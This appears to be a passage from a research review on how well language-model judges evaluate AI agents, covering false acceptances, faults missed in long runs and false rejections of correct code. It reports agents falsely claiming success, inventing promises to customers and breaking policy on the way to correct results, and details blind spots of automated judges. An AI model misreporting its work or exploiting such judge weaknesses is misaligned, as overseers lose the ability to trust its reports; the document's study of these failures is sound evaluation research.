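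One possible explanation is that web runs and patches fail in different ways. On a web task that no agent can complete, a run may end in obvious confusion, while on a feasible task it may stop just short of the goal. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had made the purchase.

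A failed patch usually looks finished, so to recognize the failure the judge has to know roughly what the right fix is. If most agents can find the fix, the judge probably can too, and it will notice a patch that does something else. On an issue that almost no agent solves, the judge has little to compare the patch with. This would fit the argument that judges accept more wrong work on tasks they cannot solve themselves, though Zhou and colleagues found only limited support for that argument.

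This explanation is still a guess. The share of other agents that solved a task is a property of the task, so it does not show how close a particular failure came to success. The web tasks also came from five benchmarks of differing difficulty. Once Li controlled for the agent and the benchmark, the web trend roughly halved and was clearly above zero for only 4 of the 15 evaluators. Similar controls halved the trend for code, to between 20 and 24 points, but it remained clear for all three judges.

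The difference may also depend on the judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a language model that scored patches from a single 32-billion-parameter agent. That judge was more lenient on easy issues, even though they came from SWE-bench Verified, as Li's did.

Raw false-acceptance rates can mislead because the effect of the task runs in opposite directions for web and code agents. Weak web agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, which raises their false-acceptance rates and partly hides how much more often judges accept strong agents' failures. For code, the task effect widens that gap, so the raw spread among Li's 35 agents exaggerates it.

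### Could the test results be wrong?

If the tests failed good patches, and did so more often for strong agents, some of the judges' apparent errors would be correct verdicts. GPT-5.5 reviewed patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it disputed 23.4% of the failures, which suggests that the tests do fail some good patches. In 18 of these 41 disputes, it judged that the tests might require something more specific than the issue did.

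However, GPT-5.5 disputed strong agents' labels no more often than weak agents' labels, with a rank correlation of −0.003. When Li adjusted each agent's false-acceptance rate for these disputes, the correlation between false acceptance and agent success fell only from 0.85 to 0.81 for GPT-5 mini and changed by about 0.01 or less for the other two judges.

This sample included at most five accepted failures per agent, so it could miss a modest trend. Li also prepared the patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labelled any when the paper appeared.

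### Could the agent be talking the judge round?

Agents usually end a run with a message describing their work, and stronger models may write more convincing ones. These messages cannot explain the main result, because the judges saw only patches. Li ran a separate randomised experiment to test whether showing the messages would increase false acceptance.

The experiment used 21 agents and 100 issues. Each judge saw a patch in three ways: alone, with the agent's closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The unrelated message was a placebo to test whether extra text had an effect regardless of its content.

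On failed patches, the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals included zero, and the highest upper limit was 3.5 points. The unrelated message made no clear difference either. These effects are far too small to explain the gap of more than 20 points between stronger and weaker agents, although the effect could be larger for particular agents.

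An agent's words may influence the verdict more when the judge reads the whole trajectory. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed success. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

Removing the prose may not be enough, though. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges could detect when an agent had wrongly reported success. In one test, the judges saw only the agent's calls to other software. GPT-4o's best AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, even with a checklist stating that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. The judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of calls as a sign that the task was complete.

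Favouritism towards a judge's own model family does not explain the pattern either. In the web data, Li found that a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but the Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

### Harder to detect, or scored higher across the board?

A judge may accept more of a strong agent's failures because it is worse at telling them from successes, or because it gives all of that agent's work higher scores. A stricter threshold for strong agents would correct for uniformly higher scores, but it could not make the judge better at telling failures from successes.

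Iyengar found evidence that reward models, which are trained to score answers, give higher scores to a stronger model's answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong mathematics answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. Iyengar then gave each Llama model its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as expected by chance.

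The falling Youden index in Li's study does not settle the question, because the index depends on the threshold. Suppose GPT-5 mini's scores for right and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width. Raising every score by half a standard deviation would increase its median acceptance rate from 87% to 95% for right patches and from 66% to 82% for wrong ones. The index would fall from 0.21 to 0.13, but the AUC would not change.

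Both effects may be at work, since the judges in Wang's study had lower AUCs on the larger of two models' mathematics answers.

Ordinary software tests also pass wrong programs more often when stronger models wrote them. Iyengar measured the share of programs failing a thorough set of tests that had passed the simpler tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The share was 1.5% for the early open model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, it rose closely with the model's success rate (rank correlation 0.97).

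Confident wording and tidy code don't affect whether a program passes a test, so the result suggests that stronger models' wrong programs work on more inputs than weaker models' wrong programs do. Strong models may also fail mainly on problems with weak tests, which would produce some of the same correlation.

### Agent capability and judge weakness

Li's study is observational. The agents also differ in their settings and the style of their patches, among other things, and the study did not vary capability while holding these fixed. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers contain fewer surface errors. This is a plausible cause, but Li did not test which features of a patch persuade a judge.

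The study also cannot show that using a weak judge causes the pattern. GPT-6 Sol is probably more capable than most of the models behind the 35 agents, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Yet across those agents, its contrasts had the strongest correlation with success, at 0.87.

GPT-6 Sol judged better overall, with median error rates that imply a Youden index of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. A more capable judge may therefore make fewer errors but still miss strong agents' failures most often. None of the three judges had the tests or the rest of the code, and a judge that could run the patch might behave differently.

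### A general tendency to accept

The argument from fewer visible mistakes assumes that the judge accepts work when in doubt, and many judges do seem to. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge the feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

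Larger models show the same tendency. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Judges still tend to accept wrong answers even when they have the correct answer to compare with. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and gave every judge the correct answer. For the three best judges, false acceptances made up roughly 60% to 65% of the errors.

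Laddha and colleagues also found that judges tended to be more accurate on the stronger of two models' answers, which seems to conflict with Li's result. Both can be true, because overall accuracy depends on how often the judged model is right:

accuracy = s × (acceptance rate on right work) + (1 − s) × (rejection rate on wrong work)

Here *s* is the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both models. If the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of its wrong answers, the judge's accuracy is 77%. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the judge's accuracy is 88.5%. The judge looks more reliable on the stronger model even though it catches a smaller share of that model's errors.

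Some judges reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. But researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting text, so the errors may have been easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

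## Faults inside a long run that the judge does not notice

Li's judges read one patch at a time, but an agent's run can contain dozens of steps. A judge can miss a fault in one of those steps either because it doesn't recognise the fault in the material it reads or because that material doesn't include the fault. A more capable judge could help only in the first case.

### Four hundred runs with known faults

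*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a test that separates the two cases. It simulates a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and reply. A script produces correct runs by following this procedure. Another program makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so each faulty run differs from its clean original by a single known fault. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults, all labelled exactly without human annotators.

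The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In one condition, it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, with instructions not to flag a run just because the steps weren't shown.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Faulty runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 |
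| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 |
| Stops before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | 0.66 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 |

The first four faults do not change the reply, so the judge could not have seen them, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of these runs. Anyone who measured only recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, would wrongly credit it with finding up to three quarters of the faults.

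### Why paired discrimination is zero

The last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which the judge flags the clean originals:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Flagging a run is the same as rejecting it, so this measure is the Youden index with the correct work limited to the runs that the faulty ones came from.

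When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the judge receives the same text for the faulty run and its original. With random sampling turned off, it should give both the same verdict. It flagged 17 of the 50 runs where the agent used the wrong tool and the originals of those same 17, so the rate was 34% for both groups. With random sampling on, the two verdicts in a pair could differ, but both runs are equally likely to be flagged, so the expected difference is still zero. This holds for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, however capable it is.

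The comparison has to use matched pairs because the judge's flag rate on correct runs depends on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 correct runs in which the customer had already had a refund. It flagged none of the other 50 clean runs. Mohammadi removed the eligibility check only in cases where a refund was due, and this judge often flags those even when the run is correct. Comparing the 74% flag rate on the runs without the check with the 33% rate on all clean runs would give a Youden index of 0.41, even though the judge never noticed the fault.

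Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### Missing a fault in plain view

When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with those four faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, which were in its input in both conditions. Eight of those 9 were the same sentence, an apology with a €10 voucher, which it caught every time. It flagged only 1 of the 42 runs with the other three invented sentences.

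In one of these runs, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The judge mentioned the reply in its explanation in 39 of the 41 misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. It apparently read the reply without comparing it with the tool results.

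Judges may notice faults inserted by a program more easily than an agent's own. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5-14B as the agent 60 times, and a rule-based checker found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 of those runs. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved.

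*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a similar weakness with stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on customer-service tasks. None of the five judges reached an AUC above 0.65 in separating real successes from false claims of success, under any of five prompts, even with the benchmark's full task specification. The judges scored runs containing phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, regardless of the real outcome.

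A simple word-frequency classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the conversations contained evidence that the judges did not use. However, the study also used the wording of the agent's closing message to identify false claims of success.

### Wrong arguments and undefined tools

An agent can choose the right tool but give it the wrong argument, such as the wrong year in a search. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls a judge's failure to notice this "argument blindness", and its failure to notice a call to a nonexistent tool "hallucination blindness". To test for such weaknesses, the paper defines nine ways of damaging a correct run, including changing an argument, inserting a call to a made-up tool, altering a tool's result and cutting the run off halfway.

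KC reports results only for one small model judging ordinary text, not for agent runs. How often judges miss calls to undefined tools is therefore still unknown, but the answer may matter little in practice, because a program can check every call against the list of available tools.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges notice wrong arguments. They took runs by research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations, and had a language model insert one fault at a time. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. This produced 472 pairs. Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately, and a judge counted as correct only if it gave the original the higher score.

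| Where the fault was | Pairs | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Among faults in tool use, judges most easily noticed the wrong choice of tool, and GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 cases. The best judge was correct on 59.7% of the 67 pairs with wrong arguments, missing search conditions or irrelevant results. On the 54 pairs in which the agent made claims that its sources did not support, the best result was 51.9%.

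A tie counts as a miss, so 50% is not the chance level, and a judge can score low without preferring the damaged version. Some faults are also tiny. In one pair, the only change is a verb that no longer agrees with its subject, and a judge that gives both versions of a long report the same mark has arguably not made a mistake.

The judges detected more faults when they scored only the affected step, with the earlier steps as context. On the reasoning faults, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Both inputs contained the fault, so judges probably miss faults more often when rating a whole run, though the two prompts also asked for different ratings.

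### Losing track across turns

A judge can detect some faults only by comparing distant parts of a conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, mostly with five to nine customer turns, and human reviewers read them in full.

In one batch, the automated pipeline found 2 of the 9 recurring defects that the reviewers found (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). The pass-or-fail gate at the end of the pipeline flagged none of a set of 100 conversations, in which the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The researchers grouped the defects by how much of the conversation a judge must read to recognise them.

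| Defect | What the judge needs | How often it was caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
| Agent describes items that are not in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| Agent orders without confirmation, or ignores a confirmation | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent stays in a handover to staff after the customer says "nevermind" | Whole conversation | Almost never |
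| Agent loses track of which order the customer is confirming | Whole conversation | Almost never |

The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the gate ignored those scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, so most of the misses were not cases of the judge failing to notice a fault. The ratings are also broad categories rather than measured rates.

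The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. None caused the gate to fail a conversation. The miss rate therefore measures the whole pipeline and is weak evidence of what the judge could recognise.

Zhang and colleagues treat the judge's notes as real detections but do not compare them with human labels. Two annotators independently read a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The higher count is 19% of the sample, whereas the judge noted a possible bug in 57% of conversations. The samples differ and each annotator missed some defects, but many of the judge's notes may have been wrong.

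### Breaking rules on the way to a correct result

An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules, for example by refunding the correct amount without checking eligibility. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). They ran three agents on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores runs largely by the final state of a database. GPT-5 then read the full transcripts, the company's policy and the expected solution, and checked six conditions, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately.

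| Agent | Retail: benchmark success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: benchmark success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but below Kimi when successes with violations were not counted.

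The benchmark's check looks at the result, so it misses skipped steps that leave the result unchanged. Also, many of the violations were misstatements rather than forbidden actions. A weak judge did not cause these misses. In the airline runs, policy breaches made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the agent.

Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags. Because the check covered only flagged runs, it does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also audited its own runs and may have been more lenient with them.

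### Hard cases for judges of phone agents

Judges of phone agents often work from screenshots, which may not show whether the agent has finished its task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 apps, with success labels from human annotators. They tested six judging methods with five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and agents trained on the verdicts of more accurate judges generally did better.

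The researchers then looked for runs that at least four of five existing methods judged wrongly when all five used the same model. They found 48 of these hard failures with GPT-5 mini and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Cause | Error | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored a condition of the task | False acceptance | 5 | 27 |
| Agent completed only part of the task | False acceptance | 5 | 27 |
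| Screen looked right but the result was wrong | False acceptance | 8 | 17 |
| Judge relied too much on the last screenshot | False rejection | 12 | 1 |
| Judge did not recognise a valid end state | False rejection | 9 | 4 |
| Change was not visible on screen | False rejection | 7 | 1 |
| Agent did not visibly confirm an action | False rejection | 2 | 1 |

In one false acceptance, the user asked for the nearest parking lot, and the judges passed a run in which the agent opened a parking lot without checking the distance. In another, the agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it.

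Missing evidence can also lead to a false rejection. One agent added songs to a queue but never opened it, so no screenshot showed the result and the judges marked the successful run as a failure. Only 22 of the hard failures were common to both models, which suggests that most depend on the judge as well as the run.

### Do stronger judges notice more?

Only some of these studies compared judges of different strength.

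| Study | Judges | Was judge strength varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B | Barely, and with models from different families |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Five models on customer-service runs | Yes |
| KC | One 7-billion-parameter model, on text only | No |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Fourteen models | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One unnamed model | No |
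| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models, but only two for the hard failures | Yes |

On the research-agent runs in *Time to REFLECT*, the stronger of two models from the same company scored higher on tool-use faults. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 50.8% and GPT-5 mini scored 34.8%. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini both scored 37.1% on reasoning faults, and GPT-5 mini scored higher on faults in final reports, with 43.5% against 38.0%.

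Which model judged phone agents better depended on the method. GPT-5 mini scored 90.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.7% with a method that used screenshots from the whole run. With a method that used only the final screen, GPT-5 mini scored 76.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 81.5%.

In Mohammadi's test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its answers contained some information about the faults that its verdicts did not reflect. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so the result may be due to the prompt rather than the model's size.

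## Why judges reject correct work

Judges that miss real faults can also report faults that do not exist. On short programs, some judges reject most of the correct ones.

### Seven hundred tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five judges more than 700 Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so they could measure false rejection and false acceptance on the same tasks. The judges saw the requirement and the code but could not run anything.

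The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a repaired program.

The table gives the share of correct programs that each judge rejected on the two larger benchmarks.

| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: explain | HumanEval: explain and repair | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: explain | MBPP: explain and repair |
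|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

As GPT-4o's false rejections rose, its false acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero on HumanEval and from 3.7% to about zero on MBPP. On HumanEval, it accepted 4 fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, the third prompt would be worth using only if a false acceptance were more than 19 times as harmful as a false rejection.

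A stricter threshold could explain the whole change, even if the judge became no better or worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. If GPT-4o's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold far enough to raise false rejection from 26.2% to 73.2% would lower false acceptance from 2.4% to less than 0.1%, which is consistent with the zero that Jin and Chen observed.

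The other judges reacted less strongly or less consistently. When Mistral had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it became more lenient, and its false-acceptance rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. All five judges rejected more correct programs with the third prompt than with the first, though the increase for Gemini and Claude was at most 10 points on these two benchmarks.

### The reasons judges gave

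Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. Four reasons accounted for 87.2% of them. A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the requirement is to return the sum of the even numbers from 1 to *n*, and the program is:

```python
def sum_even(n):
    return sum(range(2, n + 1, 2))
```

The program is correct. For *n* = 6, it adds 2, 4 and 6 and returns 12. A judge could still reject it for any of the four reasons.

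| Reason | Share of false rejections | What such a claim might be here |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported logic error | 48.2% | The program never checks whether a number is even |
| Invented requirement | 14.1% | The program should raise an error if *n* is negative |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The range stops too early and leaves out *n* |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The program should add the first *n* even numbers |

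Complaints about speed, style or rounding were rare, so the judges were mostly claiming that the programs did not work. Running the example with *n* = 6 would show that the boundary claim is false. Jin and Chen later overturned many false rejections by running the original programs alongside the judges' repairs.

The largest and least informative category of reasons consists of general claims that an algorithm is wrong or lacks a step. Judges often make these claims without giving an input on which the program would fail.

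*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found some of the same problems. In 19% of the false rejections, the judge had misunderstood what a statement in the code did. Other rejections were based on code the judge could not see, such as parts of the standard Java library. In a few cases the judge was right, because the program was wrong but had passed its tests.

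Agents that write checking programs seem to have a similar weakness. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write programs that check solutions to a task. In all 36 configurations, these programs accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, often because of a check that the task did not justify. Some agents never tested whether their program would accept anything, and others tested it only on solutions that passed the unjustified check.

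### The verdict came before the explanation

Jin and Chen's longer prompts required the judge to give its verdict before explaining it. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not have caused GPT-4o to reject correct programs.

The prompt's wording must have changed the verdicts. Asking for a repair may suggest that the work needs one, or it may call for a stricter review. Jin and Chen acknowledge that the prompts may have changed the criteria the judges applied.

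The order also means that the reasons in the table may be justifications for a verdict the judge had already given, not its causes. When Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the judges' explanations with their verdicts, it found 61 contradictions in its own output. In 93% of them, it had rejected a program and then argued that the program was correct. That is few compared with GPT-4o's hundreds of false rejections, so by its own assessment most of its explanations at least agreed with its verdicts.

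Even when judges were right to reject a program, they often misidentified the bug. When they rejected buggy HumanEval programs, they nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but they named the right type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the judge.

Asking judges to analyze code before giving a verdict can reduce false rejections. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) asked judges to describe what the program should do, describe what it actually did, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt to 14.6% with this one.

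Another prompt told the judge to list the program's requirements and check each one before giving a verdict. This lowered GPT-4o's false-rejection rate to 28.0% on HumanEval but raised it from 36.3% to 51.7% on MBPP, so analysing first does not reliably reduce false rejections. The experiment also used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the judges had become more accurate or just more lenient.

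The error rates with a verdict-only prompt also differed between the two studies. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs in the earlier study and 26.2% in the later one. The exact rates evidently depend on details of the setup, but both studies found a large increase when the judge also had to give an explanation and a repair.

### A frontier judge that preferred the worse agent

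False rejections can lower every agent's score. They can also reverse the ranking of two agents if the judge rejects one agent's correct work more often than the other's.

Li found such a reversal in customer-service conversations from τ-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 tasks four times, and four judges assessed the conversations.

On the 108 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points lower than Claude's. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges' verdicts correctly put Claude ahead but overstated its lead. A developer who relied on GPT-6 Sol would have chosen the worse agent, and the narrow interval would have made that choice seem well supported.

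Li traced the reversal to a procedural rule. Under the company's policy, an agent should not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, an average of 0.5 times per conversation. The benchmark's check of the final database does not cover this rule.

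Across the airline and retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of them. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations but never cited the rule.

Li's success rates imply about 391 successes for Claude and 348 for GPT-4o, so GPT-6 Sol rejected roughly 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted every conversation for which it cited the rule, its false-rejection rate for Claude would have fallen to about 61%, so the rule could account for the whole difference between the agents' rates. But GPT-6 Sol might have rejected some of those conversations anyway, since it rejected most of GPT-4o's successes for other reasons.

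A weak judge is not a plausible explanation for these rejections. GPT-6 Sol is a frontier model, far more capable than either agent it judged. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same company, rejected far fewer of the successful conversations.

### An error or a stricter standard?

Li asked GPT-6 Sol whether the agent had followed the policy, and Claude had broken it. Li therefore argues that GPT-6 Sol was not necessarily wrong about policy compliance, although its verdicts poorly predicted success as the benchmark measured it. On this view, the developer must decide which standard matters before trying to correct the judge.

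Unlike most of the false rejections of short programs, a rejection based on the rule about tool calls has some support, because the rule is in the policy that the judge received. For the short programs, the claim that `sum_even` leaves out *n* is false under any standard. Raising an error for negative numbers might be sensible, but the requirement does not mention it.

However, GPT-6 Sol seems to have applied the rule inconsistently. All of Claude's conversations broke it, yet the judge accepted about 10% of Claude's successes and cited other reasons for rejecting most of the rest. It never cited the rule against GPT-4o's successes, though many of them also broke it. Perhaps it detected only frequent violations, or mentioned only the fault it judged most serious. Li's keyword search for citations may also have missed some.

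A stricter standard is therefore only part of the explanation. GPT-6 Sol's Youden index on the retail conversations was 0.11, so its verdicts contained very little information about whether the agent had completed the task. Showing that the judge instead measured policy compliance well would require labeling the conversations for compliance and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts.

A customer may not notice when an agent breaks the rule against calling a tool and replying in the same turn, but would notice a wrong refund. A single pass-or-fail verdict treats the two faults alike. If the judge reported task success and policy compliance separately, the developer could decide how much each should count.

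### Why some judges look lenient and others harsh

The same model can be lenient in one study and harsh in another. GPT-6 Sol's errors were mostly wrong acceptances when it judged patches and wrong rejections when it judged customer-service conversations. GPT-4o judged the same programs much more harshly when the prompt changed.

| Judge | Work | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
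| GPT-6 Sol | Coding agents' patches (medians) | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Customer-service conversations | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval programs, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval programs, explain and repair | 0% | 73.2% |
| One of eight models, chosen at random | Answers to mathematics problems | 50.7% | 6.9% |

The last row comes from Iyengar. These figures cannot rank the judges, because the studies differ in their tasks, prompts and wrong answers.

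Part of the difference comes from the kind of incorrect work each study used. Jin and Chen's buggy programs were short functions with a known defect, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Li's failed patches were real attempts by coding agents, and they usually looked finished. A judge that was equally ready to accept work in both studies could catch nearly all the buggy functions and still accept many failed patches.

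Some tasks also give a judge more possible objections than others. A judge that reads only an issue and a patch mainly has to decide whether the patch fixes the issue, but one that reads a company policy and a long conversation can find many rules that the agent might have broken. This would push verdicts towards rejection, especially if a single violation is enough to fail the run.

The difficulty of a problem mostly affects how judges grade correct work. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems, often after solving the problem wrongly themselves. In their data, according to *Checking the Checkers*, judges rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. But difficulty cannot explain most of GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval, because GPT-4o can solve most of those problems.

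A prompt can make judges reject more correct work even when it adds no new rules. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), adding one example of correct code and one of incorrect code made the judges better at identifying incorrect programs, but it also made every judge reject more correct ones.

Laddha and colleagues told judges to be strict or lenient. The lenient instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% when it gave quick verdicts, apparently because it gave credit for reasonable attempts. The strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, apparently because its reasoning raised doubts about correct answers. The larger Qwen3-14B hardly changed with either instruction when it gave quick verdicts.

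These judges were given the correct answer, which left less room for interpretation. GPT-4o was not given one in Jin and Chen's experiment, and its false-rejection rate rose by 47 points on HumanEval. Changes in wording may therefore affect a capable judge's verdicts only when it has no definite answer to compare with.

Automatic checkers that are not language models also differ in whether they mostly reject correct work or accept wrong work. *Checking the Checkers* found that programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Software tests mostly err by passing faulty programs because they do not cover the faults. The review concludes that which error is more common depends on what a checker examines and who built it.

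An experiment that uses only correct programs, like Jin and Chen's earlier one, can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances.

### Weak judges and strong authors

Some evidence links false rejection to weak judges. With the verdict-only prompt on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 57.3% of the correct programs, while the four larger judges rejected between 25.6% and 35.9%. Llama also had the highest false-acceptance rate, at 17.1%, so besides being stricter, it was worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Its Youden index was about 0.26, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

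Comparisons between other weaker and stronger judges point in both directions.

| Work | Weaker judge | False rejection | Stronger judge | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programs | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | GPT-4o | 26.2% |
| Programs in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* | Qwen Coder 3B | 22% | GPT-4.1 mini | 16% |
| Coding agents' patches | GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% |
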